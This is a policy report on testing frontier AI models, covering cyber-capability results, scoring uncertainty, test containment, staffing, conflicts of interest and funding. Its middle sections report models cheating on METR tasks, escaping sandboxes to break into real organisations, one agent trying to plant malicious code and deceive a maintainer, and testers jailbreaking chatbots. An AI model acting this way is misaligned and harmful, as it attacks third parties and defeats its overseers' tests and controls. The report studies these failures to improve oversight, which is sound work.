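Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which required the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these tasks by difficulty, and for the harder ones it averaged the results of five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

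Each of those tasks tests a skill in isolation, but an attack on a company requires many steps in the right order, so the institute also used simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

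Mythos Preview did not complete the test on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

The test probably understated the model's ability by limiting each attempt to 100 million tokens, because the model was still improving when it reached that limit. But the test probably also made the attacks too easy. The networks had no human defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

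According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sceptics argued that the alarm about Mythos Preview was exaggerated because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several hacking benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is consistent with the test result, because safeguards and human defenders may have prevented harm, but it shows that a score on a simulated network poorly predicts how much damage will follow a release.

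### What three successes in ten can prove

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds 3 times in 10, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The chance of three or more successes would be less than 2.5% if the true rate were below 7%, as would the chance of three or fewer if it were above 65%.

Mythos Preview's 30% isn't strong evidence that its true success rate is below the 50% pass mark in the earlier example of a hacking standard. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still score three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time.

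The standard must therefore specify whether the tester or the developer has the burden of proof. If the tester has to show that a model is above the mark, with the whole interval over 50%, the model would need to succeed in at least nine of ten attempts. If the developer has to show that it is below the mark, the model could succeed at most once. A score from two to eight would not be enough to show either.

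More attempts narrow the interval slowly. With 30 successes in 100, the interval would run from about 21% to 40%, entirely below half. Those 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the original test. A stricter pass mark also takes many attempts to check. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, and it takes 59 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 5%.

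Comparisons between versions have the same problem. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their results about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

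All these intervals measure how much results vary by chance on a particular network under particular limits. Running the test more times would not show whether the network resembles a real company's.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* cautions that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's estimates ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

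OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without its guardrails. It also gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, a set-up guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. With its standard tools, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids.

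| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. That is why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

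Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with something it has not shown. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on scores that OpenAI supplied about its own model.

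If the limit were 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. A standard should therefore set the scoring rule before the test begins. When cheating could change whether a model passes, the tester should get extra time to repair the affected tasks and rerun them.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. The informal understanding was that they would look only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

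### Keeping the model contained

Testers must also prevent the model from harming anyone during the test. They often weaken its safeguards, give it hacking tools and let it keep trying for hours, so a mistake in the set-up can let it attack a real organisation. In 2026 this happened in tests run by OpenAI, by the evaluation company Irregular and by UK AISI.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its hacking evaluation runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which a model reached the internet from an environment provided by Irregular and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

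When the three models encountered signs that their targets were real, only the newest decided to stop, and Anthropic thought that even it had gone too far. The oldest recognised that the targets were real and continued. The second suspected this, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model's judgment to contain it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that nobody at Anthropic noticed the earliest incident when it happened in April, and that the affected organisations learned a model had broken in only when Anthropic contacted them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, which Irregular has since corrected. The problem also affected tests of OpenAI's models. If a few evaluators do most of the testing, one evaluator's mistake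 can affect tests for several developers.

UK AISI intentionally gave the models internet access because it wanted them to have the tools a real attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

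The institute found no lasting harm, and its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Faulty instructions had also convinced the agents in some runs that they could not solve the task within the rules. In an earlier test that was accidentally impossible to solve, a model had tried to get into the institute's own systems. Checking that a task can be solved within the rules therefore makes a test safer, in addition to its scientific value.

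UK AISI and OpenAI have each set out what they will change or review. Together, their lists suggest the following minimum for a dangerous test:

- no internet access unless someone has justified it for that test
- isolation that works even if the model tries to get out
- live monitoring that can block an action or stop a run
- strict control of passwords and other credentials
- a check that each task has a solution within the rules
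- agreed conditions for stopping, and rapid notice to the developer if something goes wrong

These safeguards take time and may make a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that the safeguards help but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

An accident can also stop testing. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests for several weeks, according to Reuters. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most of its work only around 1 October. That was about two months after the incident, or twice the length of a 30-day deadline.

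### How many teams

Suppose a testing body has to examine 24 frontier releases a year for 30 days each. That makes 720 days of testing a year, so on average about two tests would be under way at once. If releases happen independently, the number under way follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for events that occur at random around a steady average. Five or more tests would then be under way about 5% of the time, and four teams would be enough for the other 95%. With 15 people on each team, the body would need 60 testers, not counting managers or support staff.

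| Teams of 15 | Testers | Share of the time with more tests than teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 32% |
| 3 | 45 | 14% |
| 4 | 60 | 5% |
| 5 | 75 | 2% |

On average, two of the four teams would be free at any given time. They would be needed to write new tests, collect human results and repair tasks that models have learned to cheat on. But if fixes and re-tests stretched the average test from 30 days to 40, four teams would be too few about 13% of the time.

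The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that releases are independent of one another. Companies watch one another's launches and may hurry to match them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and the AI Security Institute counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If the 24 releases came in 12 pairs, four teams would be too few about 8% of the time. If half the year's releases fell within two months, about six tests would be under way at once during those months, and four teams would be too few about 70% of that time.

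A testing body with several models to test at once could split its staff into smaller teams. With five models, 60 people could form five teams of 12. That works for people who run automated tests, but a body with only four specialists in dangerous viruses cannot put one on every team.

A shortage of testing teams matters most where the developer can release its model once the deadline passes, as under OpenAI's plan and the American AI Security Act. If four teams are at random points in their work when a fifth model arrives, the first team will be free in six days on average, with 24 days left to test the new model. But if the first four models arrived in the same week as the fifth, every team would be busy for nearly a month, and the fifth model could be released almost untested. A developer with doubts about its model would therefore have good reason to submit it during a rush.

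If permission to release a model is automatic once a deadline passes, a model can be released untested when the tester lacks capacity. Khan would either fund the government's testing centre to keep pace with releases or replace automatic permission with an extension of limited length. She expects a shortage of experts to limit testing more than a shortage of computing power. An extension would make a company wait because its rivals had released models at the same time, which is unfair to the company but much safer than skipping the test.

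### Before and after release

Even a body with enough testers would examine each model at only one point, often after the company had used it internally for months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Mythos Preview is a mild example of trouble before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, earlier versions took reckless and unauthorised actions before the model was announced, and one published internal code against a user's wishes.

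A test at release also reveals little about whether the developer would catch such behaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct internally and told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model appeared to behave better, METR would face the harder question of whether it had improved or had only become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle this, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

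Some evaluators want to start testing during training. OpenAI's plan for a federal law would add periodic assessments by certified outsiders, and the most capable models in internal use would be among the first assessed. These changes would find some problems earlier, but the same specialists would probably have to do the work.

After release, a developer can update the model, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer on each task. The newer version of Mythos Preview came about a month after the first and finished a network that the first had failed to finish. OpenAI's plan calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't specify them. Khan expects testing to grow as versions and internal uses multiply. If each of the 24 releases had one later update that needed its own 30-day test, the same four teams would be short-handed about 36% of the time.

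## Who would do the testing

The testing body in the earlier example, which examines 24 models a year, needs 60 testers, plus staff to write the tests, keep the tests secure and negotiate with developers. Few people have done such work. METR is among the most experienced evaluators, but it acknowledged in a 2026 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that it did not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource for a new oversight body, because so much expertise has moved into private companies.

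### What each person contributes

Suppose the body has 30 days to examine a model that may be able to break into networks and give advice on dangerous viruses.

| Occupation | Contribution to the test |
|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Connects the model to its tools, runs the tasks and works out whether a failure came from the model or the set-up |
| Cyber specialist | Builds the simulated network and judges whether the same attack would work on a defended one |
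| Biologist | Writes the virus questions and judges whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory |
| Statistician | Fixes the number of attempts and the scoring rule in advance, then calculates the uncertainty |
| Security engineer | Keeps the model inside the test, and keeps thieves away from the model and the questions |
| Auditor | Checks that the developer's records support its claims and that the tested version is the one it will sell |
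| Lawyer | Negotiates access, confidentiality and the right to publish |
| Programme manager | Keeps the work on schedule and handles contact with the developer |

One person often does several of these jobs. METR is advertising for an engineer who can find faults in computer logs, spot errors in transcripts, write up the results and deal with developers and regulators. Security staff also check the tests themselves. Apollo Research wants a security researcher to find out whether an AI agent can escape from its test environment, steal data or work out that it is being tested.

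Much of this work is ordinary engineering. METR (2026) requires an infrastructure engineer to have eight years' experience of cloud systems but treats familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. Apollo Research says in a hiring notice that applicants don't need a formal background in the subject. The pool of candidates is therefore larger than the few people who already evaluate frontier models, but almost any technology company would also like to hire these engineers.

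### Headcounts and pay

The number of people at even the best-known testing centres is uncertain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, gives the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) roughly 100 employees. AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, excluding those in policy and operations. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI would then have at most about 33 people if AISI had 100, or somewhat more if AISI's own figure is right. CAISI has lost staff since it opened, and ABC News called it "tiny" in November.

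The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the number who could test a model was much smaller. A job board's undated copy of Apollo Research's *Research Scientist / Engineer* posting lists the organization's size only as a range, 21 to 100 employees.

| Organisation | Staff | Pay | Source for pay |
|---|---|---|---|
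| CAISI | Perhaps 30 or somewhat more (July 2026) | $121,785–$197,200 for a specialist in agent security (February 2026) | NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) |
| UK AISI | Roughly 100, or over 100 technical staff alone (2026) | Up to £145,000, excluding senior leaders (May 2026) | The Star |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 for all its work (2025) | No comparable figure | None |
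| METR | No reliable total | $286,000–$503,000 for an evaluator (2026) | METR |
| Apollo Research | 21–100 (undated) | £144,000–£188,000 in London or $214,000–$280,000 in San Francisco, plus shares, for a security researcher (2026) | Apollo Research |
| Frontier developers | No count of comparable staff | Some packages worth millions of dollars (May 2026) | The Star |

The British maximum is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the American one. CAISI advertised the same range for a biologist as for a security specialist, although security specialists seem to earn more elsewhere. METR offers $328,000 to $579,000 in an undated advert for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. The jobs are not identical, but METR's minimum is $130,800 above the most CAISI offered.

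Developers don't publish pay scales that include shares, so outsiders can't reliably calculate average pay. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. If that is right, shares account for much of the remaining gap in total pay, and a testing body could lose a candidate even if it matched a developer's salary offer.

### From 60 testers to a whole staff

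The table below adds the other staff that the 60 testers need. The ratio for managers and support comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which took it from organisations such as UK AISI and METR. The other ratios are assumptions.

| Staff | Ratio | People |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four teams of 15 | 60 |
| Test-builders | One for every two testers | 30 |
| Security staff | One for every ten testers and builders | 9 |
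| Standards, audit and legal staff | One for every five testers | 12 |
| Managers and support staff | One for every six to ten of the people above | 12–19 |
| **Total** | | **123–130** |

IFP's model for CAISI assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. At that rate, the body would spend $24 million to $25 million a year on salaries. IFP's allowance for benefits and running costs brings the total to about $350,000 a person, or $43 million to $46 million a year. If the 111 specialists earned the midpoint of METR's range for evaluators while managers and support staff stayed at the government rate, salaries alone would cost $46 million to $47 million. Computing power and outside contracts would be extra.

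The number of test-builders is the least certain part of the staffing estimate. IFP expects a finished test to last many years without a major update, so CAISI could hire most of its builders at the start and later move them to other work. That expectation looks optimistic, given how quickly models have outgrown earlier tests. With one builder for every tester, the total staff would rise to between 159 and 168.

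### Ways to recruit

**Special government pay.** The US Department of Homeland Security has a separate pay system for cybersecurity specialists, with salaries as high as the vice president's. Congress authorised it in 2014, but the department did not launch it until 2021. CAISI could act sooner by using existing rules for senior scientists, as IFP suggests, but those rules cap pay at about $228,000, still well below METR's minimum for an evaluator. NIST can already hire faster for some CAISI posts because of a "severe shortage of candidates", but this does not raise the salary.

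New government jobs can also be insecure. In January 2025 the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation, who are mostly recent hires. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* notes that virtually everyone at CAISI's predecessor was in this group. The administration later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, but the episode might still discourage engineers who have other job offers.

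**Fixed-term posts.** Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty" testing models, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have long worked this way, normally staying for three to five years. A short term suits people who would not give up a career at a developer. But testers leave just as they become good at recognising how models cheat, and their most likely next employer is a company whose models they have tested.

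A testing body could borrow staff from developers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre borrows specialists part-time from companies, which keep paying them. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers lend engineers to build shared testing equipment. Secondees who worked on the tests themselves would take that knowledge back to their employer, so the body should keep secondees away from held-out questions and rival developers' models.

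Universities can lend people with fewer conflicts of interest. NIST already places university researchers in its laboratories. One NIST advert for standards work, *Assistant Research Scientist*, offers $60,000 to $120,000, which might attract a recent graduate but would do little to attract an experienced engineer.

**National laboratories and federal research centres.** The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres, including MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, to assess models for hacking ability. But the centres' staff have other duties, and a centre's sponsor could recall them in a crisis, when a testing body might need them most. A centre with experience of government cybersecurity projects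 may also be unable to test a frontier model in 30 days.

**Scholarships tied to service.** Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships, as intelligence agencies have done to compete with private employers. CyberCorps, a similar programme for cybersecurity, pays for a student's degree, and the graduate then works for the government for about as long as the scholarship lasted. When the government cut hiring in 2025, many graduates could not find a qualifying job and faced having to repay the money. Scholarships are also slow, because a student who began a two-year degree now would not be available until the end of 2028.

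**Certification of individuals.** Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers rather than a step towards a job at an AI developer. Britain already has qualifications for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Under its CHECK scheme, a qualified person must lead the team that tests sensitive government systems. An AI evaluator's certificate could cover statistics, containment, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, subjects that change more slowly than the models.

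An old exam result would be poor evidence that someone could test this year's models, so certificates would need to expire or depend on recent supervised work. Exams also don't guarantee integrity. In 2022 the accounting firm EY paid $100 million after some of its auditors cheated on the ethics exams for their licences.

Better pay and fixed terms could bring in experienced people soonest, and laboratories could supply specialists who could not be hired quickly at any salary. Scholarships and certification matter more for a body expected to last at least ten years. None of these would provide a large public testing staff within a few months.

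### Changing sides

People already move between developers and evaluators. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic, whose model the institute had tested. Former developers know how companies build models and where staff are likely to overlook problems, so a testing body that refused to hire them would lose some of its best candidates.

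Employment history can also create political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A clear recusal rule would have dealt with the conflict of interest without requiring his removal, though it might not have satisfied the White House.

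Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with shareholdings more easily than with loyalties. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining and told the New York Times that doing so was "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. Ignoring the new shares that Anthropic issued in between, a $10,000 stake at the first valuation would have grown to over $2 million at the second. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they own shares in, with an exception for small holdings in listed companies. It also lets officials who must sell defer the capital gains tax, but it can't compensate them for later growth.

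The rule should also cover shares in the evaluator itself. Apollo tests developers' models, gives some staff equity, and sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents. If a developer became a large Watcher customer, an Apollo employee with shares in Apollo could lose money by upsetting that developer, even without owning any of its stock.

Recusals cause little disruption when other staff can do the same work. Federal employees normally stay off cases involving a former employer for a year. If 15 of the 60 testers had just come from five developers, three from each, at most three would have to sit out any one test. But if the body had only four virus specialists and two had just come from the same company, it would lose half of them whenever that company submitted a model. It could let those two write questions in advance and have someone else grade the answers.

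Federal employees must also withdraw from matters affecting a company they are negotiating a job with. AEF-1 could adopt this rule to close the gap Bak-Coleman found in its treatment of job offers.

The strongest argument for making testers wait before joining a developer comes from accounting. In the United States, a public board inspects some of large accounting firms' audits. KPMG hired several of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating on internal training exams. A tester who joined a developer could similarly reveal what was in a held-out test. US law bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after examining it, but a one-year wait would protect an AI test only if the testing body replaced the test within that year.

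Such rules could shrink the already small pool of qualified testers. Kratsios told Congress that people with the skills to test models can easily earn more in the private sector. A recruit who must also sell shares and then wait a year before returning to a developer gives up even more. The body could pay people while they wait. If six testers a year left for developers, paying each a year's salary of $195,200 would cost about $1.2 million, or 5% of the lower payroll estimate. A non-profit in California, such as METR, would have trouble imposing the wait by contract, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job.

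A sensible compromise would bar all staff from owning shares in developers and require them to recuse themselves during job talks, since both rules leave people free to change careers. Only staff who led a developer's tests or knew the held-out questions would have a paid waiting period before joining a developer. This would still deter a few good candidates, but a public failure like KPMG's could harm the body far more than those vacancies would.

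### Using AI to test AI

Software could reduce how many people a testing body needs. The Star describes UK AISI staff using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. At Apollo, engineers test developers' models every couple of weeks, and part of their job is to automate the process.

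Interpreting the results is harder to automate. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute released Transect, a free tool that helps people follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. People still make the judgement themselves.

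One reviewer would need about six weeks to read all 475 transcripts. If an AI screening tool flagged 48 as suspicious, the reviewer could read those and a random tenth of the rest, 91 transcripts in total, in little more than a week. The random sample would serve as a check on the tool. If the tool had missed 20 cases of cheating, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one, but if it had missed only five, the chance would fall to 41%. Both the tool and the reviewer could therefore easily miss a single disastrous action.

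An AI model used for testing is harder to trust if it comes from the company under test. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models scored their own summaries higher than other texts that people considered equally good. A testing model may similarly rate misconduct by a closely related model too leniently because the two had similar training. The company could also change the testing model between tests, or read the evaluator's questions if the model ran on the company's computers.

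Using a rival company's model would avoid relying on a checker similar to the model being tested, but it might expose one company's secrets to another. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own computers would protect those secrets, but it would probably be weaker than the model it was checking. With either option, the evaluator could plant transcripts with known cheating among the real ones and measure how many the checker found. In December 2025, NIST advertised for a researcher to evaluate and improve automated scoring (*Apply on USAJobs*).

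People should still choose the risks to test and set the scoring rule before the results come in. They should also read the random sample, decide disputed cases and take responsibility for the final report. A developer's tool can help run tasks and sort transcripts, where people can check its work, but it should not be the only reviewer of evidence that could keep that developer's model off the market.

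## Who would pay

Hassabis expects his standards body to need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Companies could fund the testers through a contract, a levy or a fee for each test. Governments, donors and insurers could also pay. Any funder that can stop the payments has some influence over the testers.

### Who can stop the money

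| Source of money | Who can cut it | What the tester has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pays an evaluator it chooses | That developer, after any report | Please the developer |
| A compulsory levy pays into a common fund | The legislature, or the agency that approves the budget | Satisfy that agency, and keep costs low enough that developers do not lobby against the levy |
| A fee for each test | Developers, by submitting fewer models | Test many models quickly |
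| Taxes | The legislature and the government of the day | Avoid embarrassing the government |
| Philanthropy | The donors | Study the risks that donors care about |
| Insurers | The insurers, by hiring someone else | Look for harms the policy covers and neglect the others |

The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord all use the first arrangement. Under a levy, payments are not tied to particular reports, but someone still controls the total amount.

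Whoever sets a testing body's total budget can weaken a testing law without amending it. If Congress passed OpenAI's plan and later halved CAISI's budget, the law would still require testing, but many models would go on sale untested.

CAISI's $10 million a year and UK AISI's roughly $80 million both come from taxpayers. Kahn thinks the White House would like the Hassabis plan partly because AI companies would pay for the testing instead.

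METR depends on donors. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, awarded it about $17 million. Its practice has been to accept no payment from developers for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by criticising a developer, but it could lose the access and credits.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in early 2025 for work on measuring what AI models can do. Grants like these paid for much of the early work in the field, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and small to support regular testing. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic.

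### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions. Many firms appeared to skip the measurements, since plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

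Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants in two industrial regions into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

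- they assigned each plant an auditor at random
- they paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

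Plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of the cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above the limit.

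The experiment does not show the effect of the central pool by itself, because all the plants in the second group got every part of the package. Duflo and colleagues did not have enough plants to test each part separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one no matter who paid.

The evidence on two of the other parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Firms that had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants outside the scheme. The 80% improvement therefore doesn't support a proposal for pooled funding that leaves out random assignment and re-checks.

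Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants now pay a fixed price for audits, and software assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant.

### From 473 plants to five developers

Random assignment works best with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If three evaluators shared five AI developers, each evaluator would expect to be assigned to every developer again soon, and so would have some reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator inside an AI company would.

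Re-checks would also be harder for AI models than for chimney emissions, which a second team can measure with the same instrument and compare with the first reading. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and the developer may have changed the model since the first test. A second team could still repeat a test on a stored copy, which would expose skipped attempts or faulty scoring.

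Re-checking 20% of whole evaluations would not be enough, because if three evaluators each tested eight of the year's 24 models, each would have about a 17% chance of going the year without a re-check. Repeating a fifth of the tasks within every evaluation would cost about the same and check every evaluator.

An accuracy bonus could do harm in AI, because an evaluator who earned more for agreeing with a second team would have reason to run familiar tests and avoid new ones that might reveal something the other team had missed. It might be better to pay evaluators a bonus for finding flaws that a second team confirms, although this would tempt them to report trivial ones.

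In Gujarat, honest reports changed how industrial plants behaved because the regulator used them to punish the worst offenders. Paying AI evaluators from a pooled fund could make them more candid, but it would not make any model safer if nobody acted on their findings.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, regard credit ratings as the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Investors once paid for ratings, but from the 1970s the companies and banks that issued bonds increasingly paid instead. Before the 2008 crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A few banks supplied much of this ratings business.

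The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reported that the rating agency Moody's earned $199 million in revenue from such products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Part of the cause was a bad forecast of house prices, which an agency paid by investors might have made too.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that payment also mattered. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

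In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that a bank could no longer refuse to pay after seeing a disappointing rating. An AI evaluator should also charge up front, but a bank that had paid up front could still take its next deal to another agency.

OpenAI and its rivals can sell their models without a favourable evaluation, so one is worth less to them than a top rating was to a bank. If the law required a pass before release, a favourable report could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, so letting developers choose and pay their evaluators would be much riskier.

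### Fees in other regulated industries

Brokers, listed companies and drug makers all pay for their own oversight, but none can withhold payment over a decision it dislikes.

| Body | Who pays | Latest sums | Who controls the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | $1,623 million in operating revenue (2026 budget) | FINRA's board, which files fee rises with the SEC |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies and brokers | $306 million levy (2026); $350 million budget (2027) | The SEC, every year |
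| Drug review at the Food and Drug Administration | Drug companies | $1,515 million in base fee revenue; $4.6 million for an application with clinical data (2027) | Congress, every five years |

**Brokers.** FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* shows that about two-thirds of its revenue comes from charges based on firms' income, trading and number of staff. Another quarter comes from fees for services such as registration and exams. FINRA leaves fines out of its budget and says it could meet its goals without imposing any. Its staff therefore have no financial reason to punish more firms or to go easy on those that pay the most.

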